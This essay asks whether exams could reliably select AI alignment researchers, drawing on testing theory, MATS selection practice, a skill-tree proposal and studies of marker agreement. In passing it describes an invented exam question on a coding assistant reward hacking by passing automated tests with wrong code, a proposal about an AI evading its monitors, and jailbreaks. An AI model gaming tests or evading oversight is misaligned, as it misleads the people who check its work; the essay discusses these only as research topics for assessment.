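# Exams and Credentials for AI Safety Researchers

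## What credentials do and how alignment researchers are chosen now

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the technical part of AI safety research, a young field whose members disagree about what good work looks like. People come to it from undergraduate courses, doctorates, software companies and policy jobs, and nobody needs a licence to do it. The question is whether an exam or another formal credential could reliably identify competent researchers.

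Funders ask for credentials because they have to pay for research before it exists. A funder who pays a stranger's salary for a year wants some evidence that the stranger can do the work. A doctorate can provide it, and so can a friend whom the funder trusts. Someone who learned the subject alone in the evenings may be just as good but have no such evidence.

The work is varied, which is part of the difficulty. Here are two invented but plausible weeks. An experimental researcher wants to know whether a new method can detect lies told by a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. On Monday she trains a small model to give false answers on one narrow subject, and by Tuesday evening the method has detected them. On Wednesday she reads the answers and finds that the false ones are all shorter than the true ones, so the method may only have been detecting length. She spends the rest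 of the week rebuilding the data and rerunning the experiment. The new result is weaker, and she has to decide whether to spend another month on it.

A theorist may spend a week without running any experiments. He wants to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to accept being switched off, and to prove that any system meeting his definition would still be useful. By Thursday he has found a counterexample, a system that meets the definition by never doing anything. He has to decide whether to patch the definition or give up the approach, and there is no known answer to check his decision against.

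People now usually enter the field through some combination of a degree, published papers, blog posts or code, a boot camp, a small grant for a project of their own, and references. MATS, a large fellowship that places newcomers with research mentors, selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and recommends nearly all of these routes to them. Its application often includes a coding test or a sample of research work, but MATS lists no exam in alignment. If another employer or funder requires one, that is not well known.

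### The case for a credential

*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection of conversations from the early 2020s with people who ran alignment projects or were trying to join them, describes how this arrangement hurts applicants. The interviewer did not sample randomly and avoided very senior people, so the collection is better evidence of what people complained about than of how common the complaints were. JJ Hepburn, whose organisation advised newcomers, said that assessing people is slow and expensive. He thought reviewers also worry more about backing a bad candidate than about missing a good one, because they have to justify whom they hire. He described some people as "capable, but unassessably so". They usually tried to solve this by getting a bachelor's degree, then a master's, then a doctorate, with each step depending on the one before. Someone who comes 53rd in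 a contest for 50 places has a weaker application next time, despite being almost indistinguishable from the person who came 50th. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for a research programme called AI Safety Camp, added that funding was hard to get without personal recommendations, which put people outside American and British social circles at a disadvantage.

This makes an exam look attractive. It could be cheap per candidate, people could take it in any country without personal connections, and a cautious reviewer could cite the result. Another reason is specific to this field. An interviewee from EleutherAI, an open research group, had many ideas for experiments that they neither ran nor discussed, because the results might help others build more capable AI. A researcher in that position cannot publish the ideas as proof of skill, but could take a test.

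Some interviewees doubted that sorting people was the problem. One, who was anonymous, estimated that the weakest 5 per cent of alignment researchers amounted to about ten people, and thought the field should fund anyone who had the aptitude and would really try. In this interviewee's view, the bar would have to rise only if thousands were working in the field. That was reasonable for a field of about 200 people, but it is less persuasive for a fellowship that now rejects more than 90 per cent of applicants. Another interviewee worried about credentialism, and said that in a field without settled foundations, senior people may have no more insight than junior ones. This objection is the more persuasive of the two today, because senior people would presumably write the exam.

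### Certificates, certification, licences and accreditation

A credential is any formal sign of competence that a third party can check. People confuse four common kinds, and medicine has familiar examples of each.

A certificate shows that someone finished a course, such as a day of first-aid training. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program*, any test at the end covers what the course taught, whereas a certification exam is independent of any particular course and usually broader. Certification is an organization's statement, after an assessment, that a person meets a standard. The institute's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010) describes it as voluntary and time-limited, so the holder has to renew it. A board-certified plastic surgeon, for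 example, is a doctor who already had the right to practise, then took further training and passed the specialty board's exams.

That prior right to practise is the licence, a legal permission that state medical boards grant in the United States. Accreditation applies to organisations and programmes instead of people. An independent group checks that an organisation or programme, such as a medical school, meets the standards of its profession. *What is Accreditation?*, also from the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, explains that certification programmes can themselves seek accreditation.

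In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) point out in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that American teachers need a "certification" to teach, so it works as a licence. They say licensing is usually justified as a way to protect the public, because incompetent practice can do lasting harm and customers often cannot tell which practitioners are competent. Protecting the public has never been the only motive. Medieval guilds set rules of entry largely to control trade, which would also have affected prices and wages. More recently, a Utah court sided with a hair braider whom a licensing board had ordered to stop, because her service posed none of the dangers the board was there to protect the public from.

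Laboratories, fellowships and funders hire alignment researchers, and members of the public do not, so voluntary certification is the more realistic model, at least for now. Margolis and her co-authors note that such a scheme is comparatively easy to set up but hard to get anyone to trust. Employers who trust it get an outside judgement of competence that they may be unable to make themselves.

Programs that select researchers may also want more from an exam than it can provide. A licensing or certification exam separates people who meet a minimum standard from people who don't. Its designers don't intend it to rank those who pass or predict who will do best in a job. A delivery company can sensibly require a driving licence, but the licence won't help it choose among fifty licensed applicants. A fellowship with twenty applicants for every place mostly needs to rank them, and an exam of minimum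 competence would shorten its list but not decide who gets a place. Using the exam for selection also changes what its makers have to prove. In *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2002), a New York case that Margolis and colleagues discuss, the court treated the teachers' licensing test as in effect an employment test, because school authorities had used the results to dismiss teachers or deny them promotion and full-time posts.

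### What a score can mean

In testing, the construct is the characteristic that a test is meant to measure, here something like competence at alignment research. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines reliability as the degree to which scores stay consistent when the measurement is repeated. An essay exam is reliable if a candidate would get much the same mark from another marker, on other questions or on another day.

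Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so it is imprecise to call a test "valid" without specifying both. The same score may be good evidence that someone has understood an introductory course but poor evidence that they should lead a project. Shepard (2016) likewise argues that research on validity should evaluate particular uses. Reliability does not guarantee validity. An exam on the titles and dates of alignment papers could produce very stable scores but give a funder almost no information about research ability.

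A criterion is the later performance that a score is supposed to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year. Researchers usually express how well the score predicts it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two measures rise together along a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in later performance that goes with differences in exam scores, so for a correlation of 0.3 that share is only 9 per cent.

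### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* offers the most useful way to put these pieces together. Kane advises writing out, as an argument, every inference that leads from a candidate's exam performance to a conclusion about the candidate, then examining the assumptions behind each. There are four inferences: from the answer to a score, from that score to what the person would score on other tasks of the same kind, from that expected score to performance at work, and from expected work performance to a decision.

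Suppose an alignment exam includes this invented question:

> A company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program it writes passes a set of automatic tests. During training, the share of programs that pass rises from 60 to 95 per cent, while the share that human reviewers judge correct falls from 58 to 41 per cent. Explain the most likely cause, and describe an experiment that would distinguish it from another possible cause.

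The expected answer is reward hacking, in which a system learns to collect its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. For instance, the assistant might write programs that just return the tests' expected outputs. A good experiment would run the programs on new tests that were not used in training. If the cause is reward hacking, the programs should pass the old tests and fail many of the new ones. If the human reviewers have merely become stricter, the programs should do about as well on both. The marking scheme gives four points for the cause and six for the experiment.

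**From answer to score.** One candidate writes that the automatic tests may themselves contain mistakes. Where the expected output is wrong, a correct program fails and a wrong one passes, so training would favour wrong programs and produce exactly the two trends in the question. This is a good answer, but the scheme gives no points for it under "cause". A marker who follows the scheme gives it zero out of four, though one who knows the subject may well give it four. Another candidate, who has memorised the phrase "reward hacking" but understands little else, gets all four points for writing it. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* tabulates the evidence relevant to each inference. For the inference from answer to score, it lists the choice and training of markers and trials of the scoring scheme. Such trials would probably reveal that the scheme omits the faulty-tests answer,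 but they would do less to resolve disagreements between markers about what a good experiment is.

A candidate might do well on a question about coding assistants because they read an article on the subject the week before. The exam's makers want to know how the candidate would do across all the questions they could reasonably have set. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that this range depends on the content and skills in the syllabus. The standard remedy is to ask more questions, spread over the subject. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps: if one question has reliability *r*, then *k* comparable questions together have reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Ten questions with a reliability of 0.2 each would reach about 0.71, and twenty about 0.83. But the formula assumes comparable questions, and a question on reward hacking may not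 draw on the same ability as one on the theorist's off-switch.

Statistical estimates of reliability are also unstable when few people take an exam, as would probably happen here in the early years. Margolis and her co-authors say that neither the older nor the newer methods deal with this satisfactorily. Their stopgap is to include enough separate questions on each important topic and to collect data until proper estimates are possible.

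The exam question puts two diverging trends side by side, so the candidate can tell that something is wrong just from being asked. At the company, there may be only a chart of the rising pass rate, and everyone is pleased with it. The figures from human reviewers won't exist unless someone has become suspicious enough to pay for them. A candidate could answer the question perfectly and still never have become suspicious without the prompt. The experimental researcher who went back to read her model's answers may owe her result to a habit that the question doesn't test.

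This is the hardest inference to support, even in professions with long experience of exams. The best evidence would show that people who pass go on to work competently and people who fail do not, but nobody can collect it when a licence is compulsory, because those who fail never practise. Voluntary certification allows a comparison. Margolis and colleagues report that board-certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, and that heart-attack patients had 19 per cent lower mortality when a certified internist or cardiologist treated them. In another study, internists in the top quarter of exam scores had 17 per cent higher odds of giving diabetes care that followed the guidelines than those in the bottom quarter. These are correlations, and doctors who seek certification may differ from the rest in other ways, so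 people dispute how much the findings prove. Still, the evidence is serious, and it exists because medicine has outcomes that people can count and most doctors agree on, such as whether the patient died. Alignment research lacks outcomes like these.

**From performance to decision.** *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, calls this last step "implications". Even if the score shows that a candidate can diagnose a faulty reward and would do so at work, a funder still has to decide what to do with that result. The candidate may be applying to do mathematical theory, where this skill matters less, or there may be forty such candidates for two grants. A strict rule could also drive away someone like the candidate who suspected the tests.

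The conclusion holds only if all four inferences do, and more ambitious conclusions need more evidence. A handful of questions like this one might support the modest claim that a person understands reward hacking well enough to begin a boot camp, particularly since a wrong admission wastes only a few weeks. A funder would need evidence about the third inference that an exam alone cannot supply before concluding from the same answers that the person deserves a year's funding for independent research.

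## Deciding what an alignment exam should test

The question about the coding assistant tests whether a candidate understands reward hacking. Many alignment researchers would call that essential, but a theorist who works on switching AI systems off might go a year without needing it. Established certifiers decide what belongs in an exam by doing a practice analysis, also called a job analysis, in which they ask people who do the work what it consists of.

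### How certifiers choose

A small panel of practitioners first breaks the job into perhaps a hundred tasks. The certifier sends the list to a much larger group, who rate how often they do each task and how much it matters. The certifier uses the ratings to draw up a blueprint, which gives each part of the job a share of the marks. A simple way to weight a task is to multiply its frequency *f* by its importance *m* and divide by the sum of these products for all tasks, so task *i* gets the weight *fᵢmᵢ* / Σ*fⱼmⱼ*.

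The certifier still has to decide how much frequency should count. Suppose the survey covered just three tasks, with both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers debug training code constantly (frequency 5, importance 3), look fairly often for a boring explanation of an exciting result (frequency 3, importance 5), and rarely decide to abandon a project (frequency 1, importance 5). The formula gives these tasks about 43, 43 and 14 per cent of the marks. If the certifier uses importance alone, the shares become about 23, 38 and 38 per cent, and the last two tasks, which test judgement, go from just over half of the exam to about three-quarters.

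In the United States the main guide is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations have published jointly since 1966, as NCME's *Testing Standards* explains. For a credentialing exam, the *Standards* call for evidence that the content matters for competent work in the occupation. This evidence usually comes from a practice analysis, but the *Credentialing checklist*, an older guide to evaluating such exams, also lists deriving the content from theory and relying on expert judgement. The founders of an alignment exam would be tempted to rely on expert judgement, because a small group of respected researchers could write a syllabus in a day.

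In *Gulino*, the New York teachers' case, the company that made the test had reviewed teacher-training materials, consulted experts and surveyed teachers and the people who train them, according to Margolis and colleagues. The court found this inadequate because the company had not started from the tasks of teaching, recorded whom it interviewed, or linked the content to what competent teaching requires. In later hearings the judge doubted that a science teacher needed to know about fine arts. A revised exam concentrated on reading and writing, and an outside organisation carried out an extensive practice analysis for it. The court's own expert objected again on almost the same grounds, but this time the court accepted the content. Margolis and colleagues suspect that it was simply harder to argue that teachers don't need to read and write. An alignment exam that tested interpretability researchers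 on game theory would face the same complaint, that they don't need the knowledge for their work.

The main international reference is ISO/IEC 17024, a standard for bodies that certify people. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a summary by Ireland's accreditation body, adds that competence can be independent of qualifications, which suits a field with many self-taught people. The draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), requires certifiers to carry out a practice analysis and keep it up to date. They must also involve subject experts and represent everyone with a significant interest, without letting any one interest predominate. That last condition would be hard to meet in alignment, because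 a few AI companies and funders pay a large share of the people a certifier would survey.

### A blueprint for alignment

Nobody seems to have run a practice analysis of alignment research. The closest thing to an official division of the field is the way MATS groups its mentors. For winter 2024–25 it used five tracks:

- Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model.
- Oversight and control researchers work out how to supervise models and limit the damage an untrustworthy one could do.
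- Evaluations researchers measure what models can do and tend to do.
- Governance and strategy researchers study rules and institutions.
- Researchers in "agency" are mostly theorists, who model ideal agents and ask how some agents can be aligned with others.

The blueprint below is the author's own illustration and is not based on a survey. Each column shows how researchers in one track might divide 100 marks, except the last, which is a simple average of the others.

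| Part of the work | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations | Theory | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and proof | 15 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 14 |
| Programming and running experiments | 30 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Designing studies and interpreting results | 25 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Knowing how AI systems could cause harm, and past work on it | 5 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 16 |
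| Choosing questions and next steps | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Writing, and understanding institutions | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 17 |

The average doesn't match anyone's job. A theorist who sat this exam would find 37 marks on programming and studies, which together make up a tenth of the theorist's own column, and only 14 on mathematics. The theorist's low weight for programming is plausible, since one researcher with a mathematical style has said that programming isn't really part of the work, whereas writing is a big part of it.

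The average also depends on who answers the survey. If 100 people replied, 40 of them from interpretability, 25 from oversight and control, 20 from evaluations, 5 from theory and 10 from governance, the weight for programming would rise from 18 to 24 even if nobody had changed their mind. The mix of fields also varies between groups in MATS's own figures. The mentors it accepted for that winter included a smaller share of interpretability researchers than the applicants did, and larger shares from evaluations and from oversight and control. Compared with those mentors, the fellows' places included a larger share in interpretability and a smaller share in governance. A certifier could defend surveying any of these groups, but would probably get a different exam from each.

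MATS produced another list in 2024, when it interviewed people from safety organisations about whom they needed and described three types. Connectors turn loose theoretical ideas into questions that others can study, iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one, and amplifiers manage people and projects well enough to make a team more productive. Many teams mainly wanted iterators, but some growing organisations put amplifiers first, and the table above has no row for management.

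One solution is a short exam for everyone plus a separate exam for each track, much as doctors all earn a general licence and then take specialty exams. Medicine has enough candidates to support this, but a theory exam might have only a dozen a year, too few to find out whether its questions separate strong candidates from weak ones.

### What if the practitioners are wrong?

A practice analysis records what people in a job do, so it works best when they are mostly doing the right things. This is a safe assumption for bridge engineers, because their bridges stand up. Alignment researchers don't have that reassurance, and some of them think their colleagues lack the most important skill.

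In a discussion in *Eli's shortform feed*, one participant suspects that some alignment researchers are so bad at controlling confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, that they never see the gaps in their ideas clearly. The participant guesses that some extremely bright people are 100 or 1,000 times better than others at avoiding this bias. Another participant broadly agrees but would call the problem a missing skill or practice, whose main symptom is that a researcher "doesn't try to counterargue one's own hopes".

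The numbers are guesses, and nobody in the exchange offers a way to measure the skill. If the guesses are roughly right, a survey would miss the skill, because people who never argue against their own ideas are unlikely to rate the habit highly. If the guesses are wrong, an exam built around the skill could fail a very good experimentalist who relies on data to correct her. Settling the question would take evidence about whose research held up, which more survey responses wouldn't provide, and theorists in particular may wait years for that evidence.

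### Messick's two faults

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who did much to shape the modern idea of validity, described two ways a test can fail to match its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to it.

An exam of sixty short questions on known ways AI systems go wrong would have the first fault. A candidate could answer all of them correctly without having worked on any problem for more than two minutes. The theorist with the broken definition needs several days of failed attempts before he can sensibly decide whether to patch it or give up, and nothing in such an exam resembles that decision.

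A question that asks for an explanation of "mesa-optimisation" could have the second fault. In alignment research, the term refers to a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly one its developers didn't intend. An engineer in Seoul may have spent two years studying how models pick up unintended goals, but in papers that call this "goal misgeneralisation". The two ideas overlap but aren't identical, and she could lose marks mainly because she learned the subject from different people. The risk is real because the field developed partly on internet forums. Someone once proposed a multiple-choice test on the classic essays of LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, as a badge and perhaps a career credential. One sample question asked whether it is possible to become sure that the Loch Ness Monster does or doesn't exist. Even if the proposed answers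 are sensible, the test would partly measure whether someone had read the essays and agreed with them.

Whether something is irrelevant depends on the job, and courts have had to decide this for other professions. Margolis and colleagues describe a law graduate with a reading disability who asked for double time on the West Virginia bar exam and received time and a half. A member of the licensing board testified that lawyers have to work under time pressure. The court sided with the board, largely because of the graduate's record in earlier exams. The argument about time pressure would be weaker for alignment researchers, whose projects often run for months, so a tight time limit on their exam would need another justification.

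In another of their cases, a court in 2014 required a chiropractic college to provide a visually impaired student with a sighted assistant to read and interpret X-rays. The ruling suggests that a chiropractor can delegate that skill. Alignment researchers can now delegate much of their programming to AI systems, so an exam that forbids such help may be testing a skill that is becoming a smaller part of the job. MATS's 2026 coding test provided an AI assistant, but one applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant frustratingly poor. Some of the difference between scores may therefore have come from applicants' patience with a bad tool, although researchers need that patience too.

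### How long a syllabus would last

Under the draft ISO/IEC standard, certifiers are to consider how mature a field is and how its technology is changing when they decide how long a certificate stays valid. Alignment is an immature field, and its technology is changing quickly.

In 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals, then a widely used introductory course, covered splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, debate between AI systems, interpretability and some theory of agents. It could not have had a week on AI control in its current sense, which is how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. The paper that established that subject only appeared at the end of 2023. A year later, control was in the name of one of MATS's five tracks. By autumn 2026 MATS had redrawn the tracks, and technical applicants chose broad ones such as "empirical" and "theory". In summer 2026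 one successful applicant regretted writing an essay about a technique called natural language autoencoders, because the topic was so popular that it was hard to stand out. A certifier that had copied the 2024 tracks into its exam blueprint would have needed new headings in less than two years.

Many professions repeat their practice analysis about every five years. If a tenth of the remaining current questions went out of date each year, 59 per cent of the exam would still be current after five years, compared with 24 per cent if a quarter did. Nobody has measured the rate for alignment, but the changes since 2022 suggest that a tenth a year is too low for questions about particular methods.

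Other material lasts much longer. *How I learned to stop worrying and love skill trees* (junk heap homotopy, 2023) lists some things that a minimally competent empirical researcher should be able to do, including multiplying two matrices, training a program to recognise handwritten digits, writing a reward function in Python, and programming from scratch the procedure by which neural networks learn. These were all still useful in 2026, though another example, summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 100 words, was out of date.

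The items that lasted would suit an exam for any machine-learning engineer. An exam made up only of such items would need little revision, but a funder would learn almost nothing from it about a candidate's skill in alignment research. The best compromise is probably to test habits that apply to any method, such as looking for a second explanation of a result, and to set them in up-to-date examples. The certifier would then need people to write new examples every year.

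### What each kind of task samples

Knowledge questions cover the most topics. At 90 seconds per question, a candidate can answer sixty in an hour and a half, enough to include every row of the blueprint. But like the question about the coding assistant, they can't test whether a candidate would notice a problem without being prompted.

MATS uses two other formats for applicants to its empirical track, each taking about an hour and a half. One is a coding test, which is closer to practical work with language models than to the algorithm puzzles common in software hiring. The other is an exercise in research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and next steps are worth pursuing, in which applicants reason about an invented research situation. MATS also changes its tests between rounds, which helps with the ageing problem.

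An exam might test research taste by describing a team that has three proposed experiments but money for only one more, then asking which the team should run and what result would change its mind. This tests judgement that knowledge questions don't test, but only in one or two situations.

A multi-hour take-home goes further by having the candidate do a small piece of research. The candidate might get a model, a dataset and a claim that some method detects lies, with a day to find out whether the claim is true. This tests several rows of the blueprint at once, including the decision to stop. Written research proposals fall in between, since they test whether someone can come up with a question but not whether they can answer it.

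The MATS times below come from its 2026 application round, and the rest of the table is a rough estimate.

| Format | What it samples | Candidate's time | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Understanding of many topics | 1–2 minutes each | Nearly free, but new questions cost money |
| Coding test | Building something small that works | About 90 minutes | Cheap where software can check the result |
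| Research-taste exercise | Judgement in one or two situations | About 90 minutes | Expensive unless the answers are fixed options |
| Research proposal | Originality and detailed planning | 45–90 minutes each | A researcher has to read it |
| Take-home research task | A small project from start to finish | 4–20 hours | Most expensive |

A take-home exam can take a lot of time to mark and to complete. If 1,000 people take one and two researchers each spend 45 minutes on every person's answer, the marking takes 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. One successful MATS applicant spent about four hours on the tests and 20 to 25 hours writing 14 answers for nine groups of mentors, and later thought that this had been too many. Someone with a full-time job and small children may not have 25 hours to spare in the week or so that MATS allows.

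An exam can save money by putting the cheap tasks first and giving the expensive ones only to people who do well. MATS does roughly this, with a short application, then tests and proposals, then interviews. But the first stage has the most influence on who is left. If it consists of knowledge questions, a candidate with excellent judgement but gaps in their reading never reaches the task that would have shown that judgement.

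### The skill-trees proposal

In the same 2023 post, junk heap homotopy proposed replacing the single exam with many small tests. The project, called Blackbelt, would arrange skills in a tree, with simpler skills as prerequisites for harder ones. Each skill has one test. A candidate submits a text, picture or video, and a council of people who have already passed decides whether to approve it. Whoever creates a skill has to pass its test first, and candidates can try as often as they like. The final test, at the top of the tree, would be to convince three to five leading alignment researchers that one's plan will work.

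Defining the content this way doesn't require a survey. People who think a skill matters write a test for it, and if others build on that test, it becomes part of the tree. This also suits a field that changes quickly, because someone can replace one small test without rewriting a whole exam.

The post also argues that using ten or two hundred tests, with as little overlap as possible, would make the system much harder to game. People game a test when it rewards one measure and ignores everything else its makers care about. Somebody who satisfies researchers on all the tests over a long period has, in the writer's view, given at least some evidence of ability. This is fairly convincing for knowledge and basic technique, because even a person who only wants to pass would have to learn to do all the different things tested.

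It is less convincing for research. The same sort of person marks every test, whatever its subject, so candidates can still learn what councils like. Having two hundred separate skills also doesn't necessarily make someone able to do research, just as a learner who can steer, brake and read every road sign may still be unable to drive through a busy junction. Splitting research ability into small parts can therefore produce Messick's first fault. Marking also takes a lot of time. If three people spend ten minutes on each of 200 submissions, one candidate takes up 100 hours of their time.

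Messick's second fault appears in the part of the proposal meant to keep out people who would use their skills to make AI more capable. After what the writer describes as three minutes' thought, they suggested tests of "alignment fit" that included putting "alignment researcher" on one's LinkedIn profile, donating part of one's income to an alignment organisation, and completing a fellowship in a major hub of the effective altruism movement. The writer didn't claim that these were good tests. They would measure loyalty, money and willingness to travel, and the fellowship test would bring back the barrier that an exam was supposed to remove.

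Replies on one of the forums that carried the post were friendly and raised no substantive objections. The writer anticipated more serious ones, including that nobody can agree on the basics of a field without settled foundations. The writer answers that researchers do know some things, and that people who say it is too early underestimate how well a system can correct itself. That is reasonable for the lower branches of the tree, though even those are harder to draw than they look. In *Is there a rationalist skill tree yet?*, someone who had tried to make a tree for the mathematics of rationality and decision theory reported trouble deciding where it should start and how to divide subjects that people learn best by returning to them repeatedly.

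Another objection is that councils would become gatekeepers. The proposed remedy is to let anyone who feels unfairly excluded create a rival skill with the same prerequisites. This protects the candidate but makes the badge less useful to a funder. If the theorists and the experimentalists each set up their own version of "can plan a research project", a funder has to decide which council to trust, and a funder who knows the field well enough to do that could probably judge the candidate directly.

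## Whether markers agree on good alignment research

Research proposals and take-home projects need human markers. If two competent researchers would give the same proposal very different marks, the candidate's result depends on who marks it, and a certifier can tell a funder only that one marker liked the proposal.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment reported in *TASTE*. Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to test whether AI models can judge research ideas, and they needed human judgements as an answer key. They started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the four-month Fellows Program run by the AI company Anthropic. They then drew up 45 questions that might have prompted proposals like these, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. The model wrote three proposals for each question,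 135 in all, each about 280 words long. One is about whether an AI system that is trying to evade its monitors learns anything useful from side effects such as delays.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety marked the proposals. Working alone, four of them read each set of three proposals, scored every proposal from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (something a full-time alignment researcher might have written), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed the same 15 proposals for an hour. Everyone could then revise their scores.

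Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether the two people in the other pair shared a researcher's preference between two proposals. They excluded agreement with the researcher's own discussion partner. This is the right comparison for an exam, because a candidate needs to know whether different markers would have reached the same verdict.

Two markers who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time, so the raw percentages overstate how well markers agree. If *p* is the rate of agreement, 2*p* − 1 corrects for this, giving 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for perfect agreement.

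| Judgements compared | Comparisons | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 370 | 53% | 0.06 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 353 | 49% | −0.02 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 76 | 59% | 0.18 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 65 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Pairs in the final benchmark | 85 | 77% | 0.54 |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and overall agreement fell from 53 to 49 per cent. That drop is too small to show that discussion made their judgement worse. Each figure could easily be off by 5 points in either direction, and probably by more, because the comparisons reuse the same ten people and the same proposals.

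The rise from 59 to 68 per cent among confident judgements is more encouraging, but it has the same weakness, since it rests on 65 comparisons (58 in the paper's text, apparently after dropping ties) and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and three of the ten supplied none. But all seven who supplied any agreed with outsiders more often on these judgements than on their first ones, though several had only two to four comparisons. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores instead of having them talk, agreement was 57 per cent, so the discussion may have added something that averaging didn't.

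Even taken at face value, the 68 per cent figure covers fewer than one in five of the judgements made after discussion. Someone building a dataset can discard the rest, but an exam board has to mark every candidate, including those whose proposals leave the markers unsure.

The 77 per cent comes from even stricter filtering. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of the 166 pairs. Four proposals still reached the limit, and without them agreement was about 70 per cent. Experienced researchers can therefore usually agree which of two proposals is better when one researcher thinks the difference is large and obvious, but candidates near a pass mark would rarely differ that much.

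### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column below is my own judgement.

| Main cause | Share | Could better marking fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, with more time |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Mostly, if candidates can answer queries |
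| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Yes, with clearer instructions |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Often, with specialist markers |
| They had different empirical expectations | 23% | No |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Only by imposing one set of weights |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Misreading and confusing text account for 23 per cent, which is a lot for experienced people paid professional rates. Spending only six minutes on each proposal is probably part of the reason. A certifier that paid markers for 20 minutes per proposal and let candidates answer their questions should be able to remove much of this.

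The two causes that better marking can't fix account for 44 per cent. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, leave detectable traces inside the model, because she liked it as a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing earlier research that suggested it was promising. They understood the proposals and each other, and agreed to disagree.

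Disagreements about what will work empirically can be just as hard to resolve. Suppose a candidate proposes to develop a lie detector on small models and then use it on large ones. A marker who expects the method to work on large models will consider the project useful, while one who expects it to fail will think it wastes four months. Running the experiment could settle the question, but the candidate needs a mark before then.

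A certifier could set the weight of each criterion itself, for instance by giving importance half the marks. Its markers would then agree more often, but a funder would have to remember that part of the added agreement came from the instructions, and that researchers outside the exam would still disagree as much as before.

### Would people's own work be easier to judge?

All the proposals in the main experiment came from one model, and several rounds of filtering had removed the weaker ones. As a result, 72 per cent of the scores were a 2 or a 3. People find it hard to agree on how to rank things that are nearly equal. A real exam would attract some candidates who had misunderstood the question and a few who were better than the markers, and the markers might agree much more about them.

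A side experiment provides a little evidence against this hope. Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and agreement was again about 50 per cent. However, nobody discussed these judgements or recorded their confidence, and the paraphrasing had made the styles similar. The human proposals also came from professionals, so they don't show what would happen with a mixed group of applicants.

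In December 2025 the team ran a test closer to a real exam. They entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection meeting for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The selectors evidently distinguished between the two, but there was only one meeting, so we can't know whether a second would have ranked them the same way.

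### Marking a criticism instead of a proposal

Proposals may be unusually hard to mark. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate criticisms of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects that have no answer to look up. They thought that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether a particular objection to it succeeds.

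One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critic objects to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true, which is a moral claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the first objection 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

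To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 criticisms and two others rated some of them, all without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed them for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were supposed to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. On average, each person's first ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final ratings were 0.06 to 0.07 away. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. One was about what a text meant, another about how compelling an intuitive example was, and the third about whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection.

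The raters even agreed closely on the strength of one criticism though they disagreed about its conclusion. This is good news for an exam in a divided field, because a marker who thinks interpretability research is a waste of time might still mark a criticism of an interpretability paper fairly.

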